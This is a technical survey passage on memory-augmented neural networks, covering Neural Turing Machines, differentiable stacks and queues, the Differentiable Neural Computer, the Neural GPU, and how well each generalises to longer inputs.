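The number of heads limits what a feedforward controller can do in one step. With one read head, it receives one read vector at a time, so it can transform a stored item but can't directly combine two items from different rows. With two read heads it can combine two, and so on. An LSTM controller can keep one item in its hidden state and combine it with another it reads later. On a sorting task, Graves and colleagues used eight heads with the feedforward controller and five with the LSTM. They suggest that the feedforward version may have needed so many because sorting is difficult with operations on single items.

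### Why the machine is not Turing-complete

Despite its name, a Neural Turing Machine with a fixed number of rows and finite precision is not Turing-complete. A memory of 128 rows of twenty 32-bit numbers, for example, holds 81,920 bits. The controller's hidden state and the heads' weightings add another fixed amount, so the whole system is a very large finite automaton.

Chung and Siegelmann reach the same conclusion about bounded-precision Neural Turing Machines, and add that such machines can still simulate Turing machines that use a bounded amount of space. With one row per square of tape, the five-state copying machine described earlier can copy 63 symbols in 128 rows, since that takes 127 squares, but not 64, which would take 129. A Neural Turing Machine that runs out of rows keeps running. Its memory is a ring, so a head that keeps moving forward returns to the first row and starts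 to overwrite it, as Graves and colleagues saw when their copying network went past its 128 rows.

Some researchers call the design Turing-complete. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) does so because Neural Turing Machines extend recurrent networks, which Siegelmann and Sontag proved Turing-complete. But that proof assumes unlimited numerical precision, which would make the memory matrix unnecessary. At finite precision, the only way to get an unlimited tape is to let N, the number of memory rows, grow.

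### Adding rows after training

Engineers can increase N without changing the controller, because none of the formulas above has a separate parameter for each row. With rows of 20 numbers and three allowed shifts, a read head needs 26 numbers from the controller at each step: 20 for the key, three for the shifts, and one each for the key strength, the gate and the exponent. A write head needs 40 more for the erase and add vectors, for a total of 66. If the controller has 100 hidden units, and each of these numbers is a weighted sum of them plus a constant, the read head has 2,626 parameters and the write head 6,666, whatever the value of N.

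The starting values may be an exception. Graves and colleagues reset the memory to preset values before each sequence but do not specify how to choose them. Collier and Beel calculate that learning the initial content of the memory adds one parameter for every number in it, or 2,560 for a memory of this size, and that learning each head's starting weighting adds N more per head. Rows added after training would have no learned starting values. The initial content need not be learned, since Collier and Beel's networks learned fastest when every entry started at the same small constant. Faria and Candido Junior avoid learning the starting weightings by starting every head on the first row, and they note that the number of rows can then vary with problem size.

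Experiments on a later design suggest that a larger memory can be useful without retraining. In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) trained the successor to the Neural Turing Machine to follow routes through graphs, using 256 rows. They then changed the number of rows and the size of the graphs. The network could handle larger graphs when it had more rows, apparently because it stored each connection in its own row. They attribute this flexibility to a mechanism, absent from the original Neural Turing Machine, that finds unused rows whatever the size of the memory.

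Adding rows gives the controller more space but makes searching by content harder. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores going into a softmax stay between fixed limits, every weight must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n increases. In a Neural Turing Machine, each row's score is its similarity to the key multiplied by the key strength. If the key strength is 10, one row matches the key perfectly and all the others have a similarity of 0, the matching row gets a weight of 0.994 in a memory of 128 rows, 0.63 with 12,800 rows and 0.017 with 1.28 million.

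Raising the key strength to about 19, a modest increase, would bring the weight in the largest memory back to 0.99. But training with 128 rows did not require the controller to learn to produce that value. A larger memory also takes more computation at each step, because every head reads or writes every row.

Addressing by location does not depend on N in this way, since a shift of +1 works the same in a memory of any size until the head reaches the end of the ring. Its accuracy does depend on the number of steps, and people add rows so that the machine can do longer tasks. If a head puts 0.999 of its shift weighting on +1 and the rest on 0 and −1, and does no sharpening, it still has 98% of its weight on the right row after 20 steps. Training on sequences of that length would therefore do little to correct the error. After 1,000 steps, only 37% of the weight is on the right row.

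## What did the Neural Turing Machine learn, and where did it fail?

The Neural Turing Machine learned procedures for copying, looking up and sorting data, and some of them kept working on inputs several times longer than any in training. It failed when it ran out of memory rows, lost track of its position in memory, or had to handle counts larger than those in training. Graves and colleagues tested it on five tasks in 2014, comparing versions with feedforward and LSTM controllers against an LSTM without external memory. They reported errors in bits per sequence.

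### Copying beyond the training length

In the copy task, the network received a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and an end marker, then had to reproduce the sequence without further input. Graves and colleagues trained it on sequences of 1 to 20 vectors. Both versions of the Neural Turing Machine learned much faster than the LSTM, although the LSTM had about 1.35 million parameters and the version with the feedforward controller had only about 17,000.

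They then tested the networks on sequences of up to 120 vectors. The LSTM was almost perfect up to 20 but failed beyond that, and the longer the sequence, the sooner it went wrong. The Neural Turing Machine copied up to 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At 120, it got a few more individual bits wrong and output one vector twice, which made every later vector come out one place late.

A duplicated vector greatly increases the bit-by-bit error because it shifts every later vector out of position. Two random vectors differ in about half their bits, so a duplicate halfway through 120 vectors would make about 240 of the remaining 480 bits wrong, even though the right vectors still appear in the right order.

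The network stored one vector per memory row and sent the copy to its output instead of writing it to memory, so with 128 rows it could copy at most 128 vectors.

### A program in the memory trace

To find out how the network copied, Graves and colleagues plotted its weightings and the vectors it wrote and read during a test sequence. At each step, almost all the weight was on one row, and the head moved forward a row at a time. During output, the read head visited the same rows in the same order and retrieved the vectors that the write head had stored. They summarised this as a program:

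1. Move the head to a starting row.
2. Until the end marker arrives, write each input vector to the current row and move forward one row.
3. Return to the starting row.
4. Read the current row, output its content and move forward one row. Repeat this step indefinitely.

The network searched memory by content to return to the start of the sequence, and used shifts to move forward. No step depends on the sequence's length, which would explain why copying kept working beyond 20 vectors.

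The trace is good evidence of where the network stored its data during that sequence, but weaker evidence that it follows this program in general. At length 120, the network output a vector twice, which a machine that carried out the four steps exactly would never do. The network's shifts are slightly blurred, so it only approximates "move forward one row".

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar discrepancy in small transformers trained on nested brackets. They replaced a network's graded attention with attention to only the highest-scoring position, much as the copying program replaces a weighting with a single row. The simplified network closely matched the original at the nesting depths used in training but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated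 how well the original generalised.

More than one program may also fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments that matched several different algorithms to one network's internal states. Other traces are hard to read. In *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) tested the successor to the Neural Turing Machine on a task of storing and repeating several sequences in turn. They suspected that it solved a short version by using a different search key each time, which would not work in general, but they found this difficult to prove because the keys and stored vectors are hard to interpret.

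A stronger test of the copying program would be to alter one stored vector during a run and check that only the corresponding output vector changes. Graves and colleagues report no such test.

### Keeping count of repetitions

Repeat copying adds a loop to the copy task. After the sequence, the network receives a number and must output the sequence that many times, followed by an end marker. Graves and colleagues trained the LSTM and the Neural Turing Machine on sequences of 1 to 10 vectors, repeated 1 to 10 times, and both learned the task perfectly.

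They then doubled the sequence length to 20 vectors and, in a separate test, the number of repetitions to 20. The LSTM failed both tests. The Neural Turing Machine copied the longer sequences almost perfectly. With more repetitions, it still copied fairly accurately but failed to stop at the right point, emitting the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh.

The network's memory trace showed it running the copying procedure repeatedly, jumping back to the start in a way that Graves and colleagues compared to a "goto" statement. It could therefore keep copying beyond ten repetitions, but it could not keep count of them. Graves and colleagues thought this was probably because the network received the count as a single number, which doesn't easily generalise beyond a fixed range.

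They had rescaled the number of repetitions to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training data. If all values from 1 to 10 were equally likely, 1 became −1.57 and 10 became 1.57. A request for 20 repetitions would then become 5.05, more than three times the largest value in training. The network had to use this number to decide when to stop, but it had only learned to do so for values between −1.57 and 1.57. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) sorts results on length generalisation by a related property: whether the information behind each decision takes only finitely many values.

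A Neural Turing Machine can also count by moving a head. Deleu and Dureau (2016), in *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines*, trained one to recognise balanced strings of fewer than 12 brackets, all of one kind. In the trace, the network wrote almost nothing to memory. Its read head moved one row in one direction for each opening bracket and one row back for each closing bracket, so the head's position recorded how many brackets were still open.

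This network remained accurate on strings about 20 times longer than those in training, whereas the best LSTM's accuracy began to decline after about twice the training length. The network added one to the count by making the same shift wherever the head was, so it did not have to learn anything new for larger counts.

### Recall, prediction and sorting

In associative recall, the network reads a list of items, then sees one of them again and must output the item that came next. *Tasklets* (2026), a benchmark for language model architectures, still draws on this task. In the 2014 version, Graves and colleagues trained on lists of 2 to 6 items, each made up of three six-bit vectors. The Neural Turing Machine reached almost zero error within about 30,000 sequences, while the LSTM had not reached that level after a million. With a feedforward controller, the Neural Turing Machine was nearly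 perfect on lists of 12 items, and its average error on lists of 15 was still below one bit per sequence.

The trace of a version with an LSTM controller suggested how it found the answer. At the marker between items, the controller wrote a compressed summary of the item just read. When the query arrived, the controller summarised it in the same way, searched for the matching row and moved forward one row to the start of the next item.

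Graves and colleagues did not test longer inputs on the other two tasks. In one of them, dynamic n-grams, the network had to predict each bit of a 200-bit sequence, where the chance of a 1 depended on the previous five bits. It did slightly better than the LSTM but never quite matched the best possible predictor. Based on the trace, it appeared to keep a tally for each five-bit context. In one mistake, it seemed to confuse the contexts 01101 and 01111 and use the wrong memory row.

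For priority sort, the network received 20 vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and had to output the 16 highest-priority vectors in order of priority. Both versions of the Neural Turing Machine did much better than the LSTM. Graves and colleagues suspected that each vector's priority determined where in memory the network wrote it, and they found that a linear function of the priority closely predicted the rows it wrote to. The network then read through the rows in order.

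### Repeating the experiments

Other researchers had trouble training the Neural Turing Machine reliably. *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines* (Zhang, Yu and Zhou, 2015) reports that the original design rarely converged on associative recall, with each model run at least five times. Graves and colleagues had not published their code, but Collier and Beel found seven open-source versions. The developers of three reported that gradients sometimes became "not a number", which made training fail. Other developers reported slow learning or gave no figures for speed.

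Collier and Beel suspected that the starting content of the memory was an important cause. They compared a small constant, learned values and random values, training ten networks for each combination of method and task. The size of the constant's advantage depended on the task:

| Task | Speed-up over learned values | Speed-up over random values |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.5 times | Random values failed in the time allowed |
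| Repeat copy | 1.43 times | 1.35 times |
| Associative recall | 1.15 times | 5.3 times |

Five of the seven open-source versions used random values. Collier and Beel tested their networks only at the training lengths, so their results show that the design can learn these tasks but not how far the learned procedures generalise.

Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, tested longer sequences with the original design. The training ranges were the same as in 2014, with up to 20 vectors for copying and up to 10 vectors and 10 repetitions for repeat copying. Aleš tested 10,000 random sequences in each condition:

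| Task | Vectors | Repetitions | Sequences with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 30 | – | 0 |
| Copy | 50 | – | 13 |
| Copy | 120 | – | 36 |
| Repeat copy | 20 | 10 | 78 |
| Repeat copy | 20 | 20 | 104 |
| Repeat copy | 10 | 20 | 4,418 |

In the plain copy task, no faulty copy had more than one wrong bit, so the design does not inevitably produce the duplicated vector seen in 2014. The repeat-copy results are harder to explain. The network did far worse when repeating a short sequence 20 times than when repeating a long one 20 times, so the number of repetitions alone cannot account for the difference.

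Le, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Neural Stored-program Memory*, trained five networks per task and tested the best one on 1,000 sequences. Their best copying network also copied 120 vectors without error. But on repeat copying, with 10 to 20 vectors and 10 to 20 repetitions, their best network averaged 405 wrong bits per sequence. Aleš's network averaged 0.018 wrong bits with 20 vectors and 20 repetitions. Networks of the same basic design, trained on the same ranges of length and repetition, can therefore behave very differently outside those ranges.

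On associative recall, Le and colleagues tested lists of 6 to 20 items and found an average of 7.66 wrong bits per 18-bit answer. Random guessing would get about nine wrong.

Faria and Candido Junior trained their stabilised version ten times on each of six tasks, including reversing strings and adding binary numbers, to see how much the results depend on the training run. Training inputs had up to 40 symbols, and test inputs had 41 to 120. Every task had at least one perfect run, but only 35% of all runs were perfect. Average accuracy was 97%, so many of the imperfect runs still gave mostly correct answers. Training can therefore produce a procedure that works at these lengths, but a typical run may not.

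### Capacity, addressing and representation

A network runs out of memory when a task needs more rows than the memory has, as when the 2014 network had to copy more than 128 vectors. If capacity is the only problem, adding rows without retraining should let the network handle longer inputs. Faria and Candido Junior increased the memory from 96 rows in training to 256 in testing, more than twice the length of the longest input, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain the errors that remained.

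In a failure of addressing, the memory has enough room but a head uses the wrong row. The duplicated vector is probably an example, since 120 vectors fit into 128 rows and a head that failed to advance would produce this error. Le and colleagues also trained a network to copy up to 40 vectors and tested it on 200. These fit into its 256 rows, but it still got an average of 16 bits wrong per sequence.

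More exact head movements might correct such errors, but more memory rows would not. *HyperENTM* (2017) describes an earlier version that used all-or-nothing movements and generalised perfectly to longer sequences in a copy task. Its designers trained it with an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradient descent.

A failure of representation occurs when the controller receives the information it needs in a form that it cannot use outside the training range. The count in repeat copying is the clearest case, if Graves and colleagues were right about the cause. Adding memory rows or making head movements more exact would not bring an input of 5.05 within the training range. A different way of counting might help, such as moving a head, as in the bracket task.

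Accuracy figures alone often cannot distinguish these failures. Deleu and Dureau's network began to do worse on strings of about 240 brackets, and they thought it had most likely run out of memory rows. But filling 128 rows would take 128 brackets open at once, and therefore a balanced string of at least 256. Random balanced strings of 240 brackets reach a maximum depth of only about 18 on average. It seems at least as likely that the head's position gradually blurred, and testing the same network with more rows could help to decide.

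## What did later memory designs change?

Later designs replaced numbered rows with stacks, made head movements exact, tracked which rows were free, or had no separate memory. Each change addressed a particular defect, such as the blurred head positions of the Neural Turing Machine. Several of these networks handled inputs far longer than those in training, although often only a few training runs produced a network that could. One design that was almost perfect on long random numbers failed on simple sums with long carries.

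### Stacks with fractional symbols

A controller with a stack doesn't have to find an address, because it only ever works at the top. Researchers tried this long before the Neural Turing Machine. Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993), in *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*, developed a design they had first outlined in 1990, in which every symbol on the stack has a length between 0 and 1. At each step the controller outputs a number between −1 and 1. A positive number pushes that length of the current input symbol, a negative number removes that length from the top, and a number close to 0 does nothing. The controller then reads everything down to a depth of 1. In one of their examples, it pops a length of 0.86:

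| | Stack, from the top down | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4 of a, 0.7 of b, 0.2 of a, 0.32 of a | 0.4 of a, 0.6 of b |
| After | 0.24 of b, 0.2 of a, 0.32 of a | 0.24 of b, 0.52 of a |

The fixed reading depth keeps the reading continuous, as gradient descent requires. Suppose instead that the controller read only the top symbol, and that an a of length 0.9 lay on top of a b. Popping 0.9 would expose the b, but popping 0.899 would leave 0.001 of the a on top, so a tiny change in one weight could switch the reading from b to a. With a reading depth of 1, the same change alters the reading by only 0.001.

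In 1989, Williams and Zipser had trained a network to control a tape by giving it the correct action at each step. Sun and colleagues trained theirs using only whether each complete string was legal. They then rounded the network's states and actions to obtain an ordinary pushdown automaton with a finite table of rules. They did this for balanced brackets, for runs of 1s followed by equally many 0s, and for a form of palindrome. The extracted automata were identical or equivalent to those defining the legal strings, so they were correct at every length. Comparing the two finite sets of rules can prove this, which no amount of testing on strings could do. The proof covers only the extracted automata, and the original networks, which could push fractional amounts onto the stack, might still fail on long strings.

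### How blending blurs a stack

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, used a different continuous stack, which Delétang and colleagues later included in their comparison of designs. The controller gives weights to three actions, push, pop and no-op (leave the stack alone), and the weights add up to 1. Every level of the stack then becomes a weighted average:

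new s[i] = push · s[i − 1] + pop · s[i + 1] + no-op · s[i]

The top level is s[0], and for that level s[−1] stands for the value to be pushed. If one action has all the weight, the stack behaves like an ordinary one. Otherwise each level is a weighted mix of the values the three actions would have put there.

Suppose the controller should leave the stack unchanged but gives no-op a weight of 0.8 and push and pop 0.1 each. Deep inside a tall stack of alternating 1s and 0s, a 1 becomes 0.8 after one such step, 0.68 after two and 0.54 after five. By then the 0s have risen to 0.46, so the two are hard to tell apart. These steps blur the stored values themselves, whereas a shift with the same weights in a Neural Turing Machine blurs only the position of the head.

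Joulin and Mikolov noticed numerical problems on very long sequences and partly solved them by rounding at test time, so that one action gets all the weight. One of their patterns was a run of a's, a run of b's and then as many c's as both runs together. They trained on patterns with fewer than 20 a's and b's in total and tested up to 60. Without rounding, the network was correct at 43.3% of the lengths, not much more than the third that lay within the training range. Rounding raised this to 100%. The network had apparently learned the right sequence of actions, and the errors came from blending them.

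Some of the learned procedures are easy to follow. To predict a run of a's followed by twice as many b's, one network pushed an item onto its first stack for each a and popped one for each b. As it popped the first stack, it put a marker on its second stack and then pushed an item for each further b. When the first stack was empty, half the b's were still to come, and the network counted them by popping the second stack down to the marker. Another network learned binary addition with ten stacks, using some to store the two numbers and one to hold the carry. For the harder tasks, Joulin and Mikolov had to restart training from different random weights, and some of the addition runs did not generalise well.

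### A stack that leaves its contents alone

Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, objected that blending compresses the stack's contents and so loses the advantage of unlimited memory. Their stack never changes a stored vector. It adds a new vector at every step, with a strength between 0 and 1, and popping reduces the strengths, starting from the top.

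For example, suppose the stack holds vector v1 with strength 0.8 and, above it, v2 with strength 0.5. The controller pops 0.7 and pushes v3 with strength 0.6. The pop removes all 0.5 of v2 and 0.2 of v1, leaving v1 with strength 0.6. A read takes a total strength of 1 from the top down, so it returns 0.6·v3 + 0.4·v1. Although the read returns a mixture, v1 is still stored exactly, and the controller can recover it later by popping v3.

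Grefenstette and colleagues also built a queue, which returns the oldest item first, and a double-ended queue, which allows access at both ends. They attached each to an LSTM, trained the resulting networks on sequences of 8 to 64 symbols, and tested them on sequences of 65 to 128. The table gives the percentage of sequences that each network reproduced without error.

| Memory | Copy, training lengths | Copy, longer | Reverse, training lengths | Reverse, longer |
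|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best LSTM) | 98 | 1 | 95 | 4 |
| Stack | 89 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Queue | 100 | 100 | 44 | 0 |
| Double-ended queue | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The queue suits copying and the stack suits reversal. The network with a stack still copied 89% of sequences at the training lengths, probably by relying on the LSTM's hidden state, but it failed completely on longer sequences.

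At first, whether training succeeded depended on the random starting weights. Grefenstette and colleagues traced this to controllers that started out popping more than they pushed. Such a controller removes each vector almost as soon as it arrives, so training gets no signal from later reads that keeping the vector would have reduced the error. After they changed one starting value to make popping less likely, every run they tried on a short copying task succeeded.

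### Exact movements, learned by trial and error

Zaremba and Sutskever removed the blur from head movements. At each step their controller assigns probabilities to moving left, staying and moving right, and a random draw selects one move. A head that moves right 1,000 times therefore ends up exactly 1,000 squares from where it started. The random draw can still select a wrong move, but after training the controller can always take the most probable move instead.

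Another advantage is that each step takes the same amount of computation however long the tape is, because the head visits only the squares around it. The stored contents are still vectors of real numbers, which ordinary gradient descent can train.

Gradient descent can't train the moves in the same way, so Zaremba and Sutskever used an algorithm called Reinforce. It estimates the gradient by averaging the following sum over many sampled runs:

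Σ_t ∇ log p(a_t) · (R_t − b_t)

Here p(a_t) is the probability of the move made at step t, R_t is the reward from that step onwards, and b_t is a forecast of that reward. The sum makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than forecast. It doesn't involve the derivative of the tape, so the moves can be all-or-nothing.

However, the estimate is very noisy, and useful runs are rare at first. A controller that chooses among three moves at random makes a required sequence of 20 moves about once in 3.5 billion attempts, but a sequence of three moves once in 27. Zaremba and Sutskever therefore started with short examples and lengthened them as performance improved. Without this curriculum, they could solve their tasks only for very short sequences.

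They also needed a special controller, with built-in connections for copying a symbol directly from the input to the memory or the output. With an ordinary LSTM controller, training succeeded on two simple copying tasks but not on reversing a sequence or copying it repeatedly. Long addition and sorting were too hard for either controller, although the model reached a reasonable score on sorting with an improvised method. A training run either solved its task within 20,000 updates or never did, and *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) reports a similar all-or-nothing pattern.

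In principle, the system is Turing-complete if its memory and running time can grow without limit. But Zaremba and Sutskever called it "not very powerful" because it was so hard to train.

### Free rows and temporal links

The Neural Turing Machine does not track which memory rows are free, and its shifts can follow a sequence only if it is stored in neighbouring rows. Graves, Wayne and colleagues addressed both problems in its successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer.

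The first addition is a usage value between 0 and 1 for every row, which rises when the controller writes there. The controller can then lower it by releasing the row after a read. To find space for new data, the system sorts the rows from least to most used. Each row gets a weight of 1 minus its own usage, multiplied by the usages of all the rows before it, so a completely unused row gets all the weight. With usages of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights are 0.8, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01.

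The second addition is a table of temporal links, L, which records the order in which the controller writes to rows. The entry L[i, j] is close to 1 if the controller wrote to row i immediately after row j. If it writes to row 5, then row 2, then row 9, the entries L[2, 5] and L[9, 2] are close to 1. Multiplying a read head's weighting by L moves the head from row 5 to row 2, and multiplying again moves it to row 9. Multiplying by L with its rows and columns exchanged moves the head backwards. The controller can therefore store a sequence in whichever rows are free and still read it in order.

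Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, describe a network trained on random graphs that could then follow a list of London Underground lines from a starting station, or plan a route from Moorgate to Piccadilly Circus. Another network, given only the parent, child and sibling relationships in a family tree, could identify someone's maternal great-uncle. A third learned by reinforcement to arrange coloured blocks as instructed. These tests show that a learned procedure can work on new data in memory, which is different from working on longer inputs.

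### Three faults and their repairs

Csordás and Schmidhuber found three faults in this design. The first was that the search by content compares the key with the whole row, even if the controller is looking for only one part of it. Suppose each of 16 rows holds a tag and 15 data numbers. The tag is 1 in one row and 0 in the others, and each data number is 1 or −1. A key that specifies only the tag has a similarity of just 0.25 to the right row, because the data count towards the row's vector length. With a key strength of 10, the right row gets only 45% of the weight. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller mask the irrelevant numbers before the comparison, which would raise this to more than 99%.

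The second fault was that releasing a row lowered its usage but did not erase its contents. If the controller marked the start of each sequence with the same tag, a later search for that tag could match an old sequence as well as the current one. The fix was to erase a row's contents on release.

The third fault was in the temporal links. A write that spreads over several rows weakens the correct links and adds false ones, and each step along the links blurs the result further. In one trained network, the links became so blurred that the controller hardly used them and searched by content instead. Csordás and Schmidhuber sharpened the weighting after each step, as the Neural Turing Machine does. The controller then followed the links in every block it repeated.

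They tested the repairs on copying up to 14 sequences in turn with 16 rows of memory, so the network had to reuse rows. The original design failed, while a version with erasing and sharpening solved the task perfectly. On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories, erasing and masking reduced the average error from 16.9% to 9.5%. Adding sharpening raised it to 11.0%, perhaps because these questions rarely require the network to read words in their original order. These experiments do not establish how far beyond the training lengths the networks would work.

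### A stack that provably doesn't drift

Repairs such as sharpening reduce the build-up of errors but do not necessarily bound it. Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020) prove in *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs* that a suitable network can keep its errors below a fixed limit at every step, however long the input.

Their stack blends push, pop and no-op in the same way as Joulin and Mikolov's, but then passes every value through a steep S-shaped function:

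h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Hx))

Here x is the blended value minus ½, and H sets the steepness. In the earlier example of alternating 1s and 0s, one badly blended step turned a 1 into 0.8. With H = 20, the function raises this value to 0.998 and lowers the neighbouring 0.2 to 0.002. The next step starts from these corrected values, so the error settles at about 0.003 instead of growing. By contrast, each pop in Siegelmann and Sontag's stack multiplies any existing error by four.

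The proof is by induction on the number of steps. If every value in the controller and the stack is within a small distance ε of its ideal value before a step, and H is large enough for that ε, then every value is still within ε afterwards. The same argument applies to each later step, so the error stays within ε however many steps are run. The required H depends on ε but not on the length of the input.

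The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Someone already knows the rules of the pushdown automaton and sets the network's weights to match them, at least closely.
- The network starts in exactly the right state.
- The function is steep enough.
- The stack can grow as long as the input requires.

Stogin and colleagues describe the extension to Turing machines as easy but prove the result only for pushdown automata. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find such weights. A steep function may make training harder, because it is almost flat away from its midpoint and so passes back only a weak gradient there.

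### Computing without a separate memory

The Neural GPU has no separate memory. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, designed it to do many operations in parallel, like the graphics processors it is named after. An input of n symbols goes into a grid of cells n long and four wide, with 24 numbers in each cell. The network updates all the cells at once, using the same learned rule to calculate each cell's new numbers from its own and its neighbours'. It does this n times and reads the answer from one edge of the grid.

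The working space and the number of updates both grow with the input length n, while the number of parameters stays at about 30,000. Kaiser and Sutskever call the design Turing-complete, but a computation that needs more than n cells of length or n rounds of updates would require extra padding in the input. The total work grows as n², which is enough for long multiplication.

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors in addition or multiplication at any length they tested, up to 2,000 bits. But this result depended on picking the best of many trained networks. They trained 729 versions with different settings and random starting weights, and usually only a few worked without error at 2,000 bits. The best of 729 networks with Joulin and Mikolov's stacks got 88% of 100-bit sums right but none at 200 bits.

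### Long numbers with long carries

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) showed in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* that larger networks could learn to multiply decimal numbers when trained on a curriculum that went from base 2 to base 4 to base 10. They also looked for inputs on which the networks would fail. Their successful networks got more than 99% of much longer random test cases completely right, but the addition networks failed when a carry had to pass through many digits, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1. Most decimal addition networks became unreliable once a carry passed through more than about six digits, and most binary ones after about 20.

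Random tests rarely include such cases. In decimal addition, a carry passes through a position only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so the chance of it passing through k positions in a row is 10^−k, or 2^−k in binary. In more than 99% of random 100-digit decimal sums, no carry passes through more than three positions. Testing on longer random numbers therefore shows little about whether a network can handle long carries.

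An average score hides the failure for the same reason. Only about four in a million random 100-digit sums contain a carry that passes through seven or more positions. A network that got all of these wrong and everything else right would still score above 99.999%. A test of 10,000 random sums would probably not include any, although a person could easily construct as many as they wanted.

Adding long carries to the training data raised the limit on carry length but did not remove it. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could be longer than that. The resulting networks usually handled carries of length 20 correctly, but not carries of length 30.

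Price and colleagues also trained a network for decimal addition from 1,121 random starting points and measured the carry length at which each began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the networks, that length was between 7 and 9 digits. For 5.5% it was at least 33, and the best network reached 112. From this distribution, they estimated that finding a network that could handle 1,000-digit carries would take about 200 million training runs.

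Networks trained to multiply also made errors when the numbers had leading zeros. One network correctly multiplied 2 by 2 but gave a wrong answer when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Another failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits when they were padded in this way. Networks from different training runs failed on different padded numbers, so averaging the outputs of several networks could remove these errors. Averaging could not fix the errors on long carries, because all the networks failed on those.

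## Does external memory help when architectures are tested on the same tasks?

External memory greatly improved results on several tasks when Delétang and colleagues trained networks with and without it on the same 15 problems in 2022. A recurrent network with a tape learned 11 of them well enough to handle strings up to 12 times longer than any in training, while the same kind of network without a tape learned four. The evidence that the memory itself caused the improvement is good for stacks and weaker for the tape. Transformers did worst, partly because of how they numbered positions in the string.

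### Fifteen tasks and five architectures

Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 models, each on a single task. During training they kept generating new random strings of 1 to 40 symbols, and they tested on strings of 41 to 500. They sorted the tasks by whether a machine needs no extra memory, a stack or a bounded tape to solve them. The main comparison covered five architectures:

- an RNN, the basic recurrent network, with 256 hidden units
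- an LSTM of the same size
- a transformer with five layers, which they tried with four ways of encoding positions and with none
- a Stack-RNN, which adds Joulin and Mikolov's blended stack to the RNN
- a Tape-RNN, which adds a tape to the RNN

The Tape-RNN's controller divides its weight among five actions. Three write to the current cell and then move one cell left, move one cell right, or stay. The other two jump left or right by the length of the input, without writing.

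Every network read the whole input before answering. It then received one blank symbol for each symbol of the answer, so it did not receive its own earlier output. The score is the percentage of correct answer symbols, averaged over the test lengths, for the best run across ten random starts and several settings. Delétang and colleagues counted 90% or more as success.

| Task | Memory needed | Guessing | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
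|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity Check (is the number of b's even?) | None | 50 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse String | Stack | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Duplicate String (write it twice) | Tape | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Binary Addition | Tape | 50 | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Bucket Sort (put digits from 0 to 4 in order) | Tape | 20 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
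| Binary Multiplication | Tape | 50 | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |

A network that scores just above chance may still have generalised to some extent. One that was perfect up to length 100 and guessed on longer inputs would score only 57%.

On reversal, duplication and addition, whether a network succeeded depended on its type of memory. Bucket Sort is an exception because five counters are enough for it, and the LSTM can count. No network came close to solving multiplication. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to too few computation steps, since their networks take one step per symbol while the work in long multiplication grows with the square of the length. Multiplying two 250-bit numbers this way involves 62,500 pairs of bits, but the Tape-RNN had at most about 2,000 steps, so more tape would not have helped. The Neural GPU, whose computation does grow with the square of the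 length, learned to multiply.

### Why more training did not help

The networks that failed on longer strings had still learned the training task. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit strings, and a standard run used only 128 million strings, so a network that did well on new strings of that length must have learned some rule. For many networks, that rule stopped working on strings not much longer than 40 bits.

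Delétang and colleagues checked whether scale would fix this by training transformers with 5 to 25 layers for 100,000, 1 million and 10 million steps. On reversal, the five-layer network's score fell with longer training, from 61.6% to 59.8% to 56.5%. The 25-layer network scored 50.0% after the longest training. No combination of depth and training time scored above 56% on duplication. They concluded that the Chomsky hierarchy sets a "hard limit" on what scaling can achieve in this setting.

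That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The additional strings all had 40 symbols or fewer, so training on them could not penalise a rule that worked up to 40 symbols and failed beyond that. Adding layers gave the network more ways to fit the short strings, but did not favour rules that also worked on long ones. The range of training lengths did matter for the Stack-RNN, which failed to generalise on reversal when the training strings had fewer than about ten symbols, probably because it memorised them, and succeeded when they were longer.

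### Did the memory structure cause the improvement?

The comparison for the stack is close to a controlled experiment, because the RNN and the Stack-RNN had the same controller and the same number of training runs. Adding the stack raised the score on reversal from 62% to 100%. Delétang and colleagues also examined how the controller used the stack. On reversal, the controller pushed until the input ended and then popped until the stack was empty. On arithmetic with brackets, it pushed its running result at each opening bracket and popped it at the closing one. On Parity Check, which needs no stack, it never pushed.

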